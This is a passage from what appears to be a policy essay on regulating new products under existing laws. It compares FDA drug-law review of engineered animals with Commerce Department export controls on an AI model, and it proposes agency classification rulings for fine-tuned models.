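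The history of engineered animals suggests that waiting for a new statute could take decades. The White House decided in 1986 to rely on existing laws, and forty years later Congress still has not replaced the drug pathway. If the FDA had waited for a better statute, AquaBounty could probably have sold its salmon as an ordinary food, which would have been worse than an imperfect review under drug law.

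An old law also comes with enforcement staff, penalties and courts experienced in interpreting it. Commerce used existing law to restrict Fable three days after its launch, without waiting for Congress to write a new statute. Relying on old law can also be temporary. David, who wants a new statute, accepts that the drug pathway can keep operating while Congress works on one.

Applying an old law to a new product has drawbacks, though. When an agency can manage with an old law, a new one seems less urgent, so a temporary solution can last for decades. A poorly suited law also makes developers collect unnecessary data and discourages them from developing some products, year after year. And an old law may give an agency power over the wrong thing. Export controls let the Commerce Department keep foreigners from using a model, but gave it no good way to set conditions for Americans who modify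 one.

Agencies could fix part of this without a new statute by adopting Argentina's most useful idea. Companies can already ask the FDA in writing how it would classify a medical device, and exporters can ask the Commerce Department how it classifies an item. Either agency could invite the same question about modified models, answer by a fixed deadline and publish its reasoning with trade secrets removed. The answers would apply only within each agency's existing powers, but a company that fine-tunes models would at least know which law it had to follow.
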